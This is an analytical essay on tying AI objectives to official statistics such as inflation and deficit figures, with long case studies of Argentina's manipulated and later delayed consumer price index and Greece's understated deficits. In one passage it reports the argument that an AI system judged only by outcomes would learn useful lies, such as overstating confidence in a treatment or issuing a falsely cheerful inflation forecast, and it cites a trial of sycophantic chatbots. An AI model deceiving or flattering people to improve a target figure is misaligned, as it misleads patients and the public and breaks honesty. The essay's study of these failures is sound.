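# Political and Corporate Control of the Statistics That Set AI Objectives

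## How a published statistic becomes an AI system's target

An AI system's target is the quantity that its developers train or instruct it to raise, lower or hold steady. Conversational systems learn their target largely from human approval. People rate or compare answers, and training pushes the model towards the answers they liked. Some researchers want the target to be a measured social outcome instead, such as employment, life expectancy or reported life satisfaction. Statistical agencies and online companies already compute figures of this kind. Anyone who controlled a figure used as a target would control part of the system's objective, because changing the figure would change what counts as success. Governments and firms have falsified, redefined, delayed and withheld statistics for reasons unrelated to AI, and that record is the best available evidence on how far an AI system could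 rely on such statistics.

In a hypothetical case, a finance ministry instructs an AI system to bring annual inflation, as reported by the national statistical agency, down to 3 per cent. The system advises on taxes, the release of grain from public stocks, and the timing of increases in bus fares and electricity tariffs. The agency calculates inflation from the consumer price index (CPI), a weighted average of price changes across a fixed set of goods and services.

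### From rising prices to a number in an objective

Between the prices that trouble people and the number that reaches the system, a good many hands are at work.

| Link | What someone decides | Who can intervene |
|---|---|---|
| Concept | Whether the worry is prices in general or, say, the living costs of poor households | Legislators; the ministry that commissions the system |
| Definition | Which goods count, what share of spending each group gets (the basket weights), whether the cost of living in one's own home belongs in the index | Agency statisticians; drafters of international manuals; a minister with power to issue rules |
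| Collection | Which shops, towns and days; what to do when an item has vanished from the shelf | Field staff and their managers; shopkeepers; firms that supply till data |
| Computation | The formula, corrections for quality and season, estimates for gaps | Analysts, programmers, the head of the agency |
| Publication | The date, the detail, later revisions | The head of the agency; ministries with early access; whoever controls the budget |
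| Objective | Which series, over what period, against which other aims | The developer and the operator of the AI system |

The computation is a weighted sum. If group i takes a share wᵢ of household spending and its prices have risen by πᵢ per cent, then

inflation = w₁π₁ + w₂π₂ + …, with the weights adding up to 1.

Suppose food makes up 40 per cent of spending and its price has risen by 20 per cent, while everything else has risen by 5 per cent. Inflation is 0.4 × 20 + 0.6 × 5 = 11 per cent. If the agency cuts the weight of food to 25 per cent, the same prices give 8.75 per cent, and the AI system would register an improvement of more than two points. The agency may have an honest reason for the cut, because households change what they buy and an index with outdated weights stops reflecting their spending, but nobody could tell that from the 8.75 per cent figure alone.

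A ministry can also influence an AI system less conspicuously, by controlling whether and when a figure is published. Figures sometimes arrive late or not at all, so the developer has to decide what the system does when a month's figure is missing. If the system reuses the last published value, withholding a bad figure has the same effect as falsely reporting no change.

A monthly index cannot rank two recommendations that a system is weighing this afternoon, so the developer also needs a model that predicts the future index from each action. Developers would fit that model to past published values, including any distortions the agency had introduced. Stray, Vendrov and colleagues (2021), in *What are you optimizing for?*, studied recommender systems, the software that chooses which posts, videos or products each user sees, and found platforms inserting measures of value at three points.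 Engineers can add the measure to the training objective, managers can track it as a headline figure and prefer product changes that improve it, or the software can use it to promote and demote items directly at the moment of display. Where managers track the headline figure, they are part of the optimiser (whoever or whatever chooses actions to improve a figure), and a false figure misleads them before it affects any code.

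### The case for outcomes

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the usual way of training on approval, relies on judgements of individual answers. *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI* (Denton, Davani and colleagues, 2026) argues that such judgements miss effects that build up over months. It cites a year-long study of cancer specialists who used AI at work, in which productivity rose at first while expertise gradually eroded. Ratings at the end of each session would have picked up the rise in productivity but not the loss of expertise. *Optimising for Flourishing* (Ruan, Teubner and Bremen, 2026) describes a trial in which Ibrahim and colleagues assigned people for three weeks to chatbots that were more or less sycophantic (inclined to agree and flatter). Those with the more sycophantic chatbot reported less satisfaction with in-person company and were more likely to return to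 the chatbot, which a company that counts return visits would have scored as a success.

YouTube had a milder version of the problem when it was trying to maximize total watch time. *Aligning AI Optimization to Community Well-Being* (Stray, 2020) retells an account by the company's vice-president of engineering from that period. After YouTube stopped recommending lurid tabloid-style videos, watch time in the group affected by the change was down half a percent at three weeks, but by three months it had risen above its old level. This is a single episode reported by the company itself, so it is weak evidence, but it shows how the assessment of a change can depend on when its effects are measured.

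Kazeev and Phan (2026) argue in *Position* that raters reward agreement more reliably than correction, and judge by fluency, confidence and length when they don't understand a subject. They conclude that developers should "optimize for outcomes, not approval", because an outcome "cannot be flattered". Developers would grade business advice by whether it leads to a business, and a medical recommendation by whether it leads to health. Where nobody can observe the outcome, Kazeev and Phan would accept proxies that correlate with it.

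Persuasion cannot change whether a patient recovers, but an AI system is trained on a record of the recovery. Somebody at a hospital, an insurer or a ministry wrote that record, and that person may gain from one entry over another. Kazeev and Phan acknowledge a gap between outcome and measurement. They would narrow it with pre-registration (fixing the measure before the results come in), scoring rules that give an honest forecast the best expected score, and supervision of the system's intermediate steps. These methods restrain the developer and the model, but none of them stops a ministry from entering false data for a pre-registered measure.

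Kazeev and Phan see another danger in outcome targets. A system judged only by results would learn to tell useful lies, such as overstating confidence in a treatment so that patients stick to it. In the inflation case, a system might find that a falsely cheerful forecast calms wage demands. Kazeev and Phan therefore treat honesty as a constraint outside the objective, which no result can override, and they define dishonesty as output that is false or misleading according to the system's own probabilities. But by that definition, a system that has absorbed a false official figure and repeats it counts as honest. Their separate requirement of factual accuracy would rule out the statement only if someone had a better figure to check it against.

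A fixed list of values, the alternative to a statistic, can become outdated. In Partnership on AI's blog post *Aligning AI to Human Values Means Picking the Right Metrics*, Stray imagines a hospital closing and access to emergency care suddenly becoming a community's priority. A list written before the closure would miss this, but a statistic on access would pick it up at the next release, provided the agency collects one. Stray also wants people to keep re-evaluating the choice of metric, partly because a metric may become less reliable with use. The advice is sound, but it gives considerable power to whoever does the re-evaluating. A company or government can replace a statistic because it dislikes the results and describe the change as an update.

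### Who would supply the figures

Stray wrote his proposal at the Partnership on AI, whose funding members include Facebook and Google. Under the proposal, a company identifies and involves the community its product affects, chooses a useful well-being metric, makes it a performance measure for managers or an objective for the algorithm (or both), and adapts as results come in. Stray draws candidate metrics from the Better Life Index of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. The index includes the employment rate, life expectancy, the homicide rate and air pollution, along with survey questions on life satisfaction and on feeling safe when walking alone at night. He sees an advantage in established metrics because experts have deliberated over them at length, and he writes that product developers "probably shouldn't be in the business of creating their own."

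A company that adopts an official indicator would in practice still create a measure of its own. The process in the blog post has the company define a proxy, a measurable stand-in for the outcome. The proxy has to use data that can be collected, cover only the people the system affects, and allow an estimate for outputs the system has not yet produced. A national life-expectancy table can't meet these requirements for a news feed. So an official indicator may be the overall goal while the algorithm optimizes a number drawn from the company's own surveys and logs, as Facebook's did in its 2018 ranking change. Stray also warns, in work published by Partnership on AI, that any measure invites cheating and gaming once it becomes a target. He proposes keeping the metric changeable and under human supervision. This works better for a metric that no longer tracks the outcome than for one whose producer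 is dishonest.

The IEEE, a professional association of engineers that also writes technical standards, covers well-being measurement in its document 7010. Schiff, Ayesh and colleagues (2020), who sat on the working group, describe a cycle of five activities in *IEEE 7010*. An organisation analyses its AI product and consults the people it may affect. It assembles a dashboard of indicators from twelve domains, including health, work, government and satisfaction with life. It plans how to collect data and then does so, starting with a baseline and including comparable people who do not use the product. It analyses the results and changes the product, then repeats the cycle. This is an impact assessment and contains no reward function, though its findings are meant to inform design.

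IEEE 7010 is more explicit than most of its rivals about where its numbers come from. The organisation must state the source of every indicator, why it chose it and any adaptation it has made. The data may come from user surveys, public government sources or usage records such as mouse clicks. But the organisation under assessment picks the indicators, gathers the data and does the analysis, and external reporting is optional. Schiff and colleagues call the use of indicators validated by rigorous research a hallmark of the standard. Such validation shows that a question or index measures what it should when people apply it in good faith, but not that the figure a particular office released in a particular year is accurate.

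Ruan and colleagues, two of them at Harvard's Human Flourishing Program and one at the consultancy WTW, go furthest towards making well-being an objective. Their *Flourishing Metrics* cover six dimensions (physical, emotional, financial, relational, spiritual and planetary well-being), which they combine with weights into one quantity, F. An AI system would then maximise

reward = αΠ + βF,

where Π is the conventional goal, such as profit or engagement, and α and β set the balance. In an economy where advanced AI had made production abundant, they would let β approach 1, so that flourishing dominates. A companion measure, Return on Flourishing, divides the change in F by the resources spent to obtain it.

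Ruan and colleagues argue that surveys are costly and too slow for companies that are adopting AI quickly, so they propose adding indicators from existing records, such as healthcare use, workforce analytics, civic participation indices and environmental monitoring. Their list includes unemployment, preventable mortality and poverty. They note that such records can mislead, since a rise in the use of support services may mean worse conditions or better access. They also give more thought to control than the other proposals do. They say that thresholds and weights should be set through a transparent process with stakeholders, "rather than determined solely by the deploying organisation", and that the whole framework needs independent validation before anyone treats it as a reward function.

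They leave open who ensures that the underlying records are accurate. Workforce analytics belong to the employer whose AI project is being assessed, and health and unemployment data usually belong to a state. A stakeholder panel could set the weights fairly and then multiply them by false numbers, and as β grows, anyone who can alter an entry in F gains more influence. One of their five tests for approving a project would help somewhat, because the result must hold under different weights, measures and time horizons. A false series might fail this test if one of the alternative measures came from a different producer, but they do not require one to.

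Denton and colleagues see a problem earlier in the process. Diary studies and panels that follow people for years do not scale well, and researchers struggle to trace a change in someone's life to one feature of one model. They write that the field needs new infrastructure to turn such evidence into training objectives. They ask whose welfare developers would be optimising, over what period and according to which values, but do not say who would run the infrastructure.

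### The objection that metrics flatten values

Some critics would reject these targets even if every figure were honest. In *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025), Joe Edelman, Tan Zhi-Xuan, Ryan Lowe and colleagues argue that the usual formats for representing values, such as utility functions and preference orderings, lose too much of what people care about. They say these formats make it hard to separate values from other signals, reason about what is right, and represent goods that people hold in common. They want AI systems and institutions to use richer models of value. Two towns may report the same average life satisfaction, one because its people have what they want and the other because its people have stopped expecting it. A system that receives only the average can't distinguish between them.

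Ruan and colleagues partly answer the objection. They keep the six dimensions visible and reject any project that pushes one of them below an agreed floor, however good its total. This preserves more than a single score would, though each dimension is still a number. The objection also bears on capture, in which a party that gains from what a figure shows controls the measurer, the body that produces the figure. The more a design combines into one headline figure, the fewer people someone has to pressure to change it. However, richer accounts of value need interpreters, and nobody has shown that interpreters are harder to pressure than statisticians.

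### Goodhart's law and three different failures

Charles Goodhart, a British economist, observed in 1975 that a statistical regularity tends to break down once officials use it for control. The general form, known as Goodhart's law, is that a measure tends to stop tracking what it measures once people treat it as a target. *Proxyeconomics, a theory and model of proxy-based competition and cultural evolution* likens the pressure from competition for a score in a school or a market to the pressure from an algorithm that maximises an objective function.

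Some notation helps to keep apart several things that go wrong under that name. Let V be the outcome people care about, T the true value of the statistic (what an honest application of its stated definition would give) and R the value that the agency reports. On a common scale the total error splits in two:

R − V = (T − V) + (R − T).

A poor proxy is a fault in T − V. The index may be honest but leave out something that matters, such as rent. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways in which optimisation makes this worse, three of which need no bad intentions. In the *regressional* variant, selecting the best-looking result also selects lucky errors. If T equals V plus an unrelated error, and both vary normally around zero, the expected outcome behind a figure t is t × var(V) / (var(V) + var(error)); with equal variances, half of the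 apparent gain is luck. In the *extremal* variant, a link that holds in ordinary times fails under extreme conditions. Mild price restraint may help households, but a freeze that empties the shops keeps posted prices low for goods nobody can buy. The *causal* variant arises when measure and outcome used to move together because of a common cause. Low inflation may accompany comfortable households in a well-run economy, but a system that lowers inflation by engineering a recession will not make households comfortable.

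In their fourth variant, *adversarial*, the people being measured have their own aims and game the measure. A supermarket chain that works out which items the price collectors check can hold those prices down and raise the rest. The collectors record exactly what they see, so R equals T. The damage is again in T − V, but this time it is deliberate.

Whoever controls a statistics agency can change the published figure without changing any prices. If a minister orders the agency to publish 8 when its own method gives 11, the error is in R − T. Manheim and Garrabrant's adversarial category covers this case, but the remedies differ. A better basket helps against a poor proxy, and secrecy about which shops the collectors visit helps against gaming. Neither helps when the agency's director follows the minister's orders. An honest optimiser with an excellent proxy would still act on the 8, a case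 that formal models of a falsified target treat directly.

Capture through definition is harder to detect. If the minister has food's weight in the index reduced and the agency applies the new weights faithfully, R and T agree, and an auditor who recomputes the index from the agency's own rules will find no error. The distortion is now in T − V, where it looks like an ordinary weakness of the proxy. Recognizing it as capture requires knowing who asked for the change and why.

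### What is in use, and what is only a plan

Some working systems already use company figures. YouTube began adding user-satisfaction measures around 2015, and a 2019 technical paper by its engineers lists satisfaction objectives, such as likes and ratings, alongside engagement objectives, such as clicks. Researchers at the telecoms company Telefónica tested a health app that matched its suggestions to personality, for example by recommending social activities to extroverts, and Stray and colleagues report a meaningful improvement in well-being. The Flourishing AI Benchmark, whose developers have scored 28 models on seven dimensions, grades the models' answers but does not measure what happens to people afterwards.

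In all these works, the use of official statistics as an AI objective is only a proposal. Stray's documented cases use platform metrics, which a company computes from its own records and surveys. Ruan and colleagues illustrate their method with a hypothetical employer and ask for business pilots. IEEE 7010 is a voluntary recommended practice, which IEEE (2020) lists as active, with no further projects under way in its working group. When Schiff and colleagues described it in 2020, the year it was published, there were no case studies of its use.

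The United Arab Emirates has the nearest thing to a state programme. In April 2025 its cabinet approved a Regulatory Intelligence Office within the cabinet's general secretariat. The planned AI system would connect federal and local laws with court rulings, government procedures and public services, use large-scale data to track the laws' daily effects on people and the economy, and suggest amendments. The government expected this to speed up lawmaking by up to 70 per cent. The announced system would monitor and advise, which is well short of maximising an index, but a cabinet office would still run the system that assesses how the government's laws are working.

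## Argentina's inflation index, 2007 to 2026

Argentina's government controlled the country's inflation figure from 2007 to 2015. It removed the statisticians in charge of the consumer price index at INDEC, the national statistics agency, and INDEC then reported inflation at between a third and a half of the rate that independent economists measured. In 2026 a different government postponed an update of the index that INDEC had built after that episode. The two governments intervened at different points in the calculation.

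### How statisticians build the index

Price collectors return to the same shops every month and record what the same items cost. Cavallo (2013), in *Online and official price indexes*, describes how to turn prices into an index, following official practice in Latin America as closely as he can. The work starts within one category of goods, such as food. Statisticians divide each item's new price by its old one and take the geometric mean of the ratios, which means multiplying the n ratios together and taking the nth root:

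R = (p₁′/p₁ × p₂′/p₂ × … × pₙ′/pₙ)^(1/n)

Multiplying each period's R by all the earlier ones gives I, the category's price level relative to a base date. The statisticians then combine the categories, using the basket weights:

CPI = w₁I₁ + w₂I₂ + …

Inflation is the percentage change in the consumer price index (CPI) between two dates. The index's weights come from surveys of household spending, which Argentina carried out in 2004–05 and 2017–18.

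Suppose the food category holds three items. Bread and milk have gone up by 10 per cent and tomatoes by 60 per cent. The cube root of 1.1 × 1.1 × 1.6 is 1.246, so food is up by 24.6 per cent. If food has a weight of 40 per cent and everything else has risen by 5 per cent, measured inflation is 12.9 per cent. Without any change in what shoppers pay, the head of the agency can lower that figure to 7 per cent by taking tomatoes off the list. If a colleague also replaces the shop price of milk with an official price that has not moved, it falls to 5 per cent.

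Someone who wants a lower inflation figure can alter the prices, the list of items, the weights or the final result. Argentine officials pressed for changes to the first three, and there is good reason to think that someone altered the final result too.

### The takeover of INDEC

Inflation reached 12.3 per cent in 2005, as the economy recovered from the collapse of 2001–02. The government responded with price controls and boycotts of retailers, and in 2006 it began to pressure INDEC's staff. *Learning from Potentially Biased Statistics* (Cavallo, Cruces and Perez-Truglia, 2016) compiles the sequence of events from newspapers and other sources. In February 2006 Guillermo Moreno, the secretary of domestic trade, tried to obtain detailed data that confidentiality law protected. The government also asked INDEC which shops its collectors visited, a list that could have been used to pressure only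 those shops.

Graciela Bevacqua, who led the team that computed the CPI, says she refused to manipulate the data. In January 2007 Moreno's assistant, Beatriz Paglieri, arrived at INDEC, supposedly for a month, and Bevacqua was then suspended. In February the government dismissed Bevacqua and gave Paglieri her job. Official monthly inflation fell from 1.1 per cent in January to 0.4 per cent in February. INDEC's director resigned in March, the head of the household survey lost her post in July, and employees' wages were cut in January 2008. Staff told the public what had happened and demonstrated every month, so Argentines had grounds to distrust the index almost from the start.

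In The Economist's *The price of cooking the books* (2012), Bevacqua says Moreno asked her to cut off the decimals of the monthly inflation rate instead of rounding them. This would reduce a monthly rate of 1.9 per cent, which compounds to 25.3 per cent over a year, to 1 per cent, which compounds to only 12.7 per cent.

The government had also negotiated price caps with the supermarket chains. In 2006 it asked INDEC to enter the capped price of a listed product even where the shop did not have it for sale. Ana María Edwin, who was running INDEC by 2012, told The Economist that the agency had artificially raised inflation in Bevacqua's day, citing as evidence that it had ignored these agreements. The magazine took her complaint as a sign that INDEC now used some government-set prices instead of the prices shoppers paid.

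Edwin also openly defended INDEC's practice of removing a product from the basket when its price jumped, saying poor people would "leave those tomatoes for the rich". Statisticians everywhere have rules for households that change what they buy. But removing an item because its price jumped keeps the increase out of the index, so every such removal lowers measured inflation.

These practices may explain only part of the gap. Cavallo compared the official series with an index of prices that supermarkets posted online, and tested whether agreed prices could account for the difference. An index of the 597 products that had ever been under price control rose about as fast as his main one, because supermarkets raised those prices quickly once a control ended. The variant that came closest to the official series simply divided the online inflation rate by three. Cavallo infers that it was probably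 easier to change the total at the end of the calculation, where only a handful of people see it, than to falsify thousands of separate prices. He has no direct proof and calls the method an open question.

INDEC made its figures harder for outsiders to check. It stopped publishing several component series and announced changes of method that it never explained. In September 2007 it altered Mendoza province's inflation rate before publication, and in May 2008 it dropped a national index that drew on price data from seven provinces. Provincial statistical offices still compiled their own indexes, but their governments depended on tax money from the federal government. Cavallo reports that seven provinces eventually announced they would stop publishing their indexes.

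### Fines for publishing another number

With INDEC's figure discredited, private consultancies began publishing their own estimates. In February 2011 Moreno wrote to more than half a dozen of them, according to GlobalCapital's 2011 report *ARGENTINA*, and gave them 48 hours to explain their methods or face a fine. The letters cited a fair-trading law against misleading advertising and accused the firms of selling false information to consumers and merchants. INDEC itself reviewed the answers.

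Firms could be fined whether or not they answered. Orlando Ferreres's consultancy and Bevacqua, who by then ran her own index, both replied and were each fined about 500,000 pesos for improper methodology. Some of the firms did not compile a price index at all and estimated inflation from other economic data. In March one consultancy stopped publishing, citing "unjust persecution". A judge rejected the fines in May, but in September the government sent new letters threatening criminal prosecution. The Congress index, an average of private estimates, appeared in May and gave the media a figure to quote.

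In 2009, President Cristina Fernández de Kirchner set up a commission of five public universities to study INDEC. The University of Buenos Aires concluded that the CPI could not be trusted as a measure of consumer prices. Among other inconsistencies, it found that INDEC's wage index had risen by 80 per cent between March 2007 and April 2010 while the CPI had risen by only 28 per cent, without a rise in productivity that could explain the gap. The other four universities did not publish their findings for fear of losing state funding, GlobalCapital reports, and the government had still not released the commission's report eight months after its completion.

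### The size of the gap, and who gained

During 2007 official annual inflation stayed below 9.7 per cent, while the rate survey respondents expected reached 30 per cent by the end of the year. Actual price measurements are available for later periods. For 2013, the last full year of the old index, Fox News (2015) reported an official rate of 10.9 per cent and private estimates of more than 28 per cent.

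| Period | INDEC | Independent estimate | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2007 to March 2011, average annual rate, supermarket goods only | 8.4% | 20.1% | Cavallo |
| Year to February 2011 | 10% | 20–30% | GlobalCapital |
| Annual rate in early 2012 | 9.7% | 24.4% | The Economist |
| Calendar year 2013 | 10.9% | more than 28% | Fox News |
| Total rise from the start of 2007 to early 2012 | 44% | 137% | The Economist |

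The Economist took its unofficial figures from PriceStats, a company connected with Cavallo's research project, so its rows and his do not come from separate sources. But the consultancies and provincial offices used other data and also found inflation two to three times the official rate.

The treasury gained, at least at first, because part of Argentina's public debt rose with the official CPI and a lower index meant smaller payments. Miguel Kiguel, a former finance secretary, estimated in 2011 that the intervention had cut the debt by $22 billion and saved $800 million in interest. Bevacqua recalls an official justifying it as a way to short-change foreign bondholders. But by 2011 the state pension system held most of the debt, so much of the loss fell on Argentines. Investors had also marked down the inflation-linked bonds, and the government had to offer higher returns on new ones. It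 paid 15 per cent on debt it sold to Venezuela in 2008. Cavallo and colleagues write that the government also falsified GDP, partly to avoid payments on securities linked to economic growth.

Bevacqua thinks the main motive was the 2007 presidential election, in which Fernández succeeded her husband, Néstor Kirchner. Cavallo similarly thinks the government wanted to hide a rise in inflation that it believed was temporary, then found it increasingly hard to admit the lie. Both are interpretations, but they fit the facts better than a desire to save money does, because the savings were small compared with the damage to Argentina's credit. The low index also made poverty look rarer, because INDEC counted people as extremely poor if they could not afford a basket of basic food, and it understated the basket's cost. Using online prices, Cavallo estimates that 6.7 per cent of the population was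 extremely poor in early 2011, against an official 2.5 per cent, and that overall poverty was 25.9 per cent, against an official 9.9 per cent.

Officials did not rely on the published inflation figure in their own decisions. In February 2011 the education ministry agreed to raise teachers' pay by 30 per cent, three times official inflation, and the government raised the minimum wage by about a quarter in both 2011 and 2012. Unions bargained on independent estimates, and households discounted the official rate. Payments on the bonds and the official poverty count were calculated by formula from the published number, without any such adjustment.

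### The IMF's censure and the rebuilding

Members of the International Monetary Fund (IMF), which lends to governments and monitors their economies, have to supply it with accurate data. The IMF (2011) welcomed a promise from Argentina in July 2011 to work with its staff on the CPI and GDP figures. Fourteen months later the IMF (2012) regretted that Argentina had not made sufficient progress. On 1 February 2013 the IMF (2013) censured Argentina for breaching its obligations, a step that Bangkok Post's *Argentina to launch new inflation data method* called unprecedented. Argentina could then lose its voting rights and even its membership. The economy minister, Hernán Lorenzino, called the censure a "double standard".

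According to MercoPress' *IMF censures Argentina remedial measures expected by September* (2013), Argentina had until 29 September 2013 to correct the data. Argentina missed the deadline, and in December the IMF (2013) noted that it had still not adopted the measures. Argentina introduced a new index in January 2014. Its monthly rates resembled the private estimates at first but began to diverge within a few months. In April the government announced it would stop publishing the official poverty figure. In 2015 the IMF acknowledged material progress since 2013 but found that Argentina was still not in full compliance and gave it another year.

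The censure may have hastened the new index of 2014, but it took an election to end the manipulation. Mauricio Macri, an opposition politician, became president in December 2015 and appointed Jorge Todesca to run INDEC. Todesca compared the agency to "scorched earth" and suspended the CPI and other price indexes, which left Argentina without a national inflation figure. Bevacqua came back as technical director and said in January 2016 that a new CPI would take eight months, but she lost her post again in February.

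By August 2016 the IMF was praising the authorities' "extraordinary efforts" to improve the data (IMF, 2016), and in November it lifted the censure (IMF, 2016). INDEC's national CPI uses December 2016 as its base, but its weights still come from the 2004–05 spending survey, and replacing them became the next dispute.

### The update postponed in 2026

In October 2025 INDEC announced that from January 2026 it would compute the CPI with weights from the 2017–18 survey. Marco Lavagna had run the agency since 2019, and his staff had worked on the update for months. The first figure was due on 10 February. On 2 February Lavagna resigned without giving a reason. A few hours later the economy minister, Luis Caputo, said the new index would not appear until the fall in inflation was "consolidated", as El País' *Renuncia el jefe de estadísticas de Argentina por las trabas de Milei* (2026) reported.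 He said that Lavagna had left over a disagreement with President Javier Milei, and that there was no need to change the index because the result would be "practically the same". Lavagna's deputy, Pedro Lines, took over.

Milei had made lower inflation his government's central achievement. Annual inflation had fallen from 211 per cent in 2023 to 31.5 per cent in 2025, but the monthly rate had stopped falling, and the 2026 budget assumed only 10.1 per cent for the year. The new weights gave services a larger share of the index. Electricity, gas, water and transport, which earlier governments had subsidised heavily, had become much more expensive, while food and clothing prices had risen less. Anyone who knew this could predict that the new index would probably show higher inflation. This makes it hard to believe that the government was indifferent to the result, though it does not prove what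 Caputo or Milei intended.

The consultancy Equilibra later estimated the difference by recalculating the index with the 2017–18 weights. Its results appear in Perfil's *La inflación de octubre fue del 2,2%* (2026). The new weights gave 2.4 per cent for October 2026, against the official 2.2; 28.1 per cent for the first ten months of the year, against 26.3; and about 35 per cent for the twelve months to October, against 33.1. The economist Santiago Casas attributed the gap to the rise in utility tariffs, but cautioned that the old index does not systematically understate inflation, because in some months the new weights would give a lower rate.

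Carrillo (2026), in *La inflación acumulada con Milei sería 15 puntos mayor*, reported a more dramatic figure from the consultancy Qualy. The article appeared in El Destape, a news site that leans towards the opposition. Qualy calculated that prices had risen by 344.3 per cent since December 2023 on the new weights, against an official 328.8 per cent. The headline accuses the government of intervening in the index, but Carrillo writes that the current index remains statistically valid. Because both totals are so high, the 15.5-point difference means that Qualy's price level would be only about 3.6 per cent above the official one after more than two and a half years. In early 2012, the independent price level was about 65 per cent above INDEC's after five years.

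INDEC's workers, who have a stake in the dispute, complained in August that the government had blocked the update for 184 days, El Ancasti's *Trabajadores del INDEC cuestionan al Gobierno por frenar el nuevo cálculo* reported. The economist José María Donati said in Perfil's *RDEco* that international recommendations call for a review of the weights every five years. He added that even the 2017–18 survey was becoming old, and that a pandemic had occurred since. He said he knew of no other country that had delayed such an update to support expectations of falling inflation.

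### Milei's complaint about the activity figures

In September the dispute over INDEC's figures extended from prices to output. INDEC's seasonally adjusted monthly indicator of economic activity fell 2.9 per cent from June to July. Milei said in an interview that the indicators were producing "any old thing" and that the official statistics "measure badly", according to Política Argentina's *Los cuestionamientos de Milei al INDEC reavivan los temores por la autonomía* (2026), an article critical of the government. He preferred INDEC's trend-cycle series, which smooths out irregular as well as seasonal movements, and argued that structural change in the economy had made the seasonally adjusted figures unreliable.

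Two days later the president's spokesman, Adrián Ravier, ruled out changing the methods behind either the activity data, which the president considered faulty, or the inflation figures. He accepted that some methods needed updating but said that changing them during stabilisation, with an election year approaching, could draw criticism from several sides. El Cordillerano's *Tras las críticas de Milei al INDEC, el Gobierno descartó cambios* (2026) reported that there was no official plan for reform.

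The government could make the economy look better without changing any data. In November its report to the Senate used the trend-cycle series to claim annualised growth of 2.5 per cent between December 2023 and August 2026, according to Infobae's *Santilli debuta en el Senado* (2026). Legislators had asked about a possible recession, after GDP fell by 0.6 per cent in the second quarter and activity in August was 1.7 per cent below a year earlier. The economy ministry replied that a turn in the economic cycle had no single definition. INDEC publishes both series, and a developer who had to choose one as an AI system's target would face the same temptation as the ministry to pick the more favourable one.

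The same report left the CPI unchanged. Diego Santilli, the cabinet chief, called the index "robust" and in line with international standards, according to Diario Popular's *Diego Santilli subordinó la actualización del bono a los jubilados*. He said INDEC continuously assessed improvements on technical grounds, but he gave no date for new weights. When the leader of the Peronist senators asked for the agency's internal papers on the subject, Santilli answered that its technical reports and memoranda were not public. In early December the old index was still in use, and INDEC was due to publish November's figure on the 15th, according to El Cronista's *Inflación diciembre* (2026).

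### Falsified prices and postponed weights

Between 2007 and 2015, the error in INDEC's figures was R − T, the gap between the reported and the true value. In 2026 INDEC seems to apply its published method faithfully, so R equals T. The remaining gap is T − V, because the index is weighted by what households bought two decades ago and so gives too little weight to bills that have since grown.

The 2026 case is easier for outsiders to check. Equilibra and Qualy could recalculate inflation because the survey weights were available and nobody had shown the underlying prices to be false. Under Moreno, outsiders had to collect prices themselves and risked a fine for publishing the result. INDEC is also unlikely to be falsifying its results to please ministers, because it still releases figures that embarrass the government. October's inflation rate was 0.4 points above the average forecast in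 the central bank's survey of analysts, and poverty rose by 4.1 points between the second half of 2025 and the first half of 2026.

There are also reasonable arguments for delay. Changing the weights breaks the series and complicates comparisons just when people are watching whether inflation is falling. A government that changed its index before an election would also face suspicion whichever way the figure moved. Statistical offices usually address that suspicion by announcing the change and its date well in advance. INDEC had done so in October 2025, but the government overrode the date a week before the first release.

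Both governments chose what went into the index based on how it would affect the result. Edwin's staff removed tomatoes because their price had jumped, and Caputo held back the new weights until inflation had fallen, when they would matter less. Manuel Adorni, Milei's former spokesman, had said the weights would change once inflation reached zero.

Even the honestly compiled index of 2026 would mislead an AI system that set electricity tariffs and bus fares to hold down the official CPI, like the one in the finance ministry's hypothetical case. Raising tariffs would add less to the index than to household bills, so the system would favour tariff increases over measures that raised the prices of goods. By contrast, dividing the inflation rate by three, as Cavallo suspects INDEC did in effect, would understate the harm of every measure but not change how the system ranked them.

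Agustín Salvia, who directs a research centre on poverty at the Catholic University of Argentina, said in December that the problem was outdated methods and weights and that people should not dismiss INDEC as a whole. In La Arena's *Agustín Salvia* (2026), he also said that INDEC's legal status "is not autonomous, it is like a secretariat", a department under a minister.

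## Greece's deficit figures and the statistician prosecuted for correcting them

Greek governments understated their budget deficit for years, although Eurostat, the European Union's statistical office, checked the figure twice a year. In 2010 Andreas Georgiou, head of Greece's new statistics agency, sent Eurostat a corrected figure. Greek prosecutors opened a criminal investigation of him the following year, and he did not clear his name until 2026.

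### A government reporting on itself

The EU treaties tell member states to avoid excessive deficits, and a protocol sets the limit at 3 per cent of GDP. The deficit is the amount by which a year's public spending exceeds public revenue:

deficit ratio = (spending − revenue) / GDP × 100

"Public" covers municipalities, social security funds and state hospitals as well as ministries. European accounting rules generally count spending when the state incurs it, even if it pays the bill years later. A country that exceeds the limit can face the excessive deficit procedure, in which the other governments set deadlines for cutting the deficit and can eventually fine a country that uses the euro.

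Eurostat is part of the European Commission, the EU's executive. Every April and October, each EU government sends Eurostat its deficit and debt figures for the past four years and its planned figures for the current year. Eurostat questions governments about the past figures and publishes them about three weeks later, with a reservation (a public warning about quality) if it has doubts. According to the Commission's *Report on Greek Government Deficit and Debt Statistics* (2010), the Commission does not compile the data itself and depends on the good will of the governments that do.

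The General Accounting Office, part of Greece's finance ministry, compiled the central government accounts. The National Statistical Service covered municipalities and social security, a payments authority inside the ministry supplied the data on EU grants, and the central bank compiled the financial accounts. The European Commission considered this division of labour fairly normal, but Greece had named only the statistical service and the central bank as statistical authorities under European law. The ministry's offices therefore produced much of the deficit figure without being bound by the rules for statisticians. The statistical service itself was not independent of the ministry. Officials sometimes passed on figures by telephone, with no written record or signature. At a meeting in November 2009, the statistical service and the accounting office agreed that this arrangement could not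 guarantee figures free from political interference.

### The first round of revisions

In March 2004 Greece reported deficits for 2000 to 2003 of 2.0, 1.4, 1.4 and 1.7 per cent of GDP. By September, after Eurostat had pressed for information and a new government had ordered an audit, Greece had revised the figures to 4.1, 3.7, 3.7 and 4.6 per cent, which put all four years above the EU's 3 per cent limit.

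Military equipment accounted for the largest part of the change in 2000, at 1.9 per cent of GDP. The Greek authorities had claimed to have full information on deliveries, but the deliveries were confidential and most of the cost was never recorded in the accounts. The authorities also overestimated the surplus of the social security funds and left out some interest. Eurostat counted eleven kinds of misreporting.

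Greece also revised its 2007 deficit after Eurostat's visits in 2008, from 2.8 per cent, just under the 3 per cent limit, to 3.5 per cent. Given the first figure, an AI system instructed to keep the deficit under the limit would have had no reason to act.

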